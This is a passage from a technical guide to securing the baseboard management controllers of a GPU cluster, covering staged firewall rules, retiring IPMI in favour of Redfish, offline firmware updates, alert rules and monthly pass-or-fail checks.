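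A month of logs may not include rare work such as a firmware update, a motherboard replacement or an emergency login, so staff should deliberately carry out each of these during the month. Someone has to explain why each logged connection is necessary before staff allow it, because it may come from an intruder or a forgotten script.

If a stricter rule blocks something important, staff can restore the previous set of rules or add a temporary exception with an expiry date.

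The BMCs' own lists of allowed addresses should be set up last, because mistakes there are harder to undo. On the Supermicro boards described in Thomas-Krenn's *Integrated IPMI Firewall of Supermicro Motherboards*, the BMC applies its rules in order, so the rule that accepts the management computer has to come before the one that drops all other traffic. Both jump hosts and both head nodes need to be on the list, or one failed machine could lock everyone out.

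### Stage 6: Turn off unused protocols

By now the firewall logs show which devices still use IPMI. Many clusters will have a mix of IPMI and Redfish. CERN's newer servers use Redfish, for example, while its older ones still use IPMI, so an operator like CERN would have to turn IPMI off one hardware generation at a time. NVIDIA's NICo already communicates with host and DPU BMCs only through Redfish, including for power control and firmware updates. Oracle's server management firmware has turned off IPMI 2.0 by default since version 5.0.0, and Oracle has removed IPMI 1.5.

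Before turning IPMI off, staff should test on one server of each model that Redfish can do everything they use IPMI for. The serial console especially needs testing, because older tools often open it through IPMI. If something breaks after IPMI is off, staff can turn it back on through Redfish. They shouldn't change Redfish settings on the same day, because a mistake could cut off access through both.

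Closing the host's channel to its BMC comes last, once the new passwords and emergency accounts have worked for some time. Staff can reopen the channel through Redfish if a firmware tool needs it.

Operators whose software uses only Redfish can do this stage right after stage 1, except for closing the host channel. They gain little by leaving IPMI on for months.

### Updates on a closed network

The NSA and CISA recommend checking for BMC updates every month or quarter, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. If a BMC needs the internet to update itself, they advise allowing only the update traffic, and only during the download. A GPU cluster doesn't need this exception if staff check the manufacturer's signatures on the update files and then bring them in through a head node.

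Dell Technologies recommends installing every BMC release, even if the notes don't mention a security fix. That is sound advice, because manufacturers don't always announce fixes, as the OpenBMC flaws showed. Staff should still try each release on one device, then on one rack.

A BMC usually restarts after an update. Lenovo's documentation for one storage product says the restart doesn't affect the running node, but operators should confirm this for their own GPU trays. An update can also restore old defaults, so staff should check the port mode, accounts and enabled protocols afterwards.

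### Alerts

BMCs behave so predictably that a few simple alerts can catch most mistakes and many intrusions:

| Alert | Source | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A BMC's hardware address appears on a production switch | Switch address tables, checked every few minutes | Block that address, then check the cable and port mode |
| A BMC asks for an address on the production network | DHCP logs | The same |
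| A BMC tries to contact another BMC | Firewall logs and traffic at the gateway | Disconnect its management cable, but leave the power on |
| A BMC tries to reach the internet | Firewall logs | Look for a cloud or time setting; if there is none, treat it as an intrusion |
| IPMI traffic appears on the office network | Network sensors | Find the device and the computer using it |

Leaving the power on preserves the BMC's working memory, which may contain the only trace of an intruder.

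A BMC's attempts to contact another BMC in the same subnet are easy to miss, because port isolation drops the traffic before it reaches the firewall. But the BMC usually first broadcasts a request for its neighbour's hardware address. With a typical private VLAN, that broadcast still reaches the gateway port, where a sensor can record it.

IBM recommends scanning for IPMI outside the trusted network and watching for unusual activity inside it. Neither method is enough for Redfish, which looks like ordinary HTTPS traffic. Searching for the BMCs' hardware addresses works for both protocols.

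### Pass-or-fail checks

Staff can run these checks every month, and after any large change to the network:

| Check | Pass |
|---|---|
| Scan all public addresses from the internet | No management interface answers |
| Scan the management ranges from an office computer | No management interface answers |
| Repeat from a GPU server, with administrator rights | No management interface answers, including the server's own BMC |
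| Connect a test computer to a BMC's switch port | It can reach only the log and time server |
| Search every switch for BMC hardware addresses | Each address is on its assigned port and nowhere else |
| Compare the inventory, password vault and cable list | Every device is in all three |
| Try factory and old shared passwords | Every device rejects them |
| Give a test computer a listed BMC address and connect it to a production port | Staff get an alert within 15 minutes |

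A scan that finds nothing may have failed. For each scan, staff should therefore set up a harmless test device that the scanner should be able to find, and count the scan as a pass only if it finds that device and no others.
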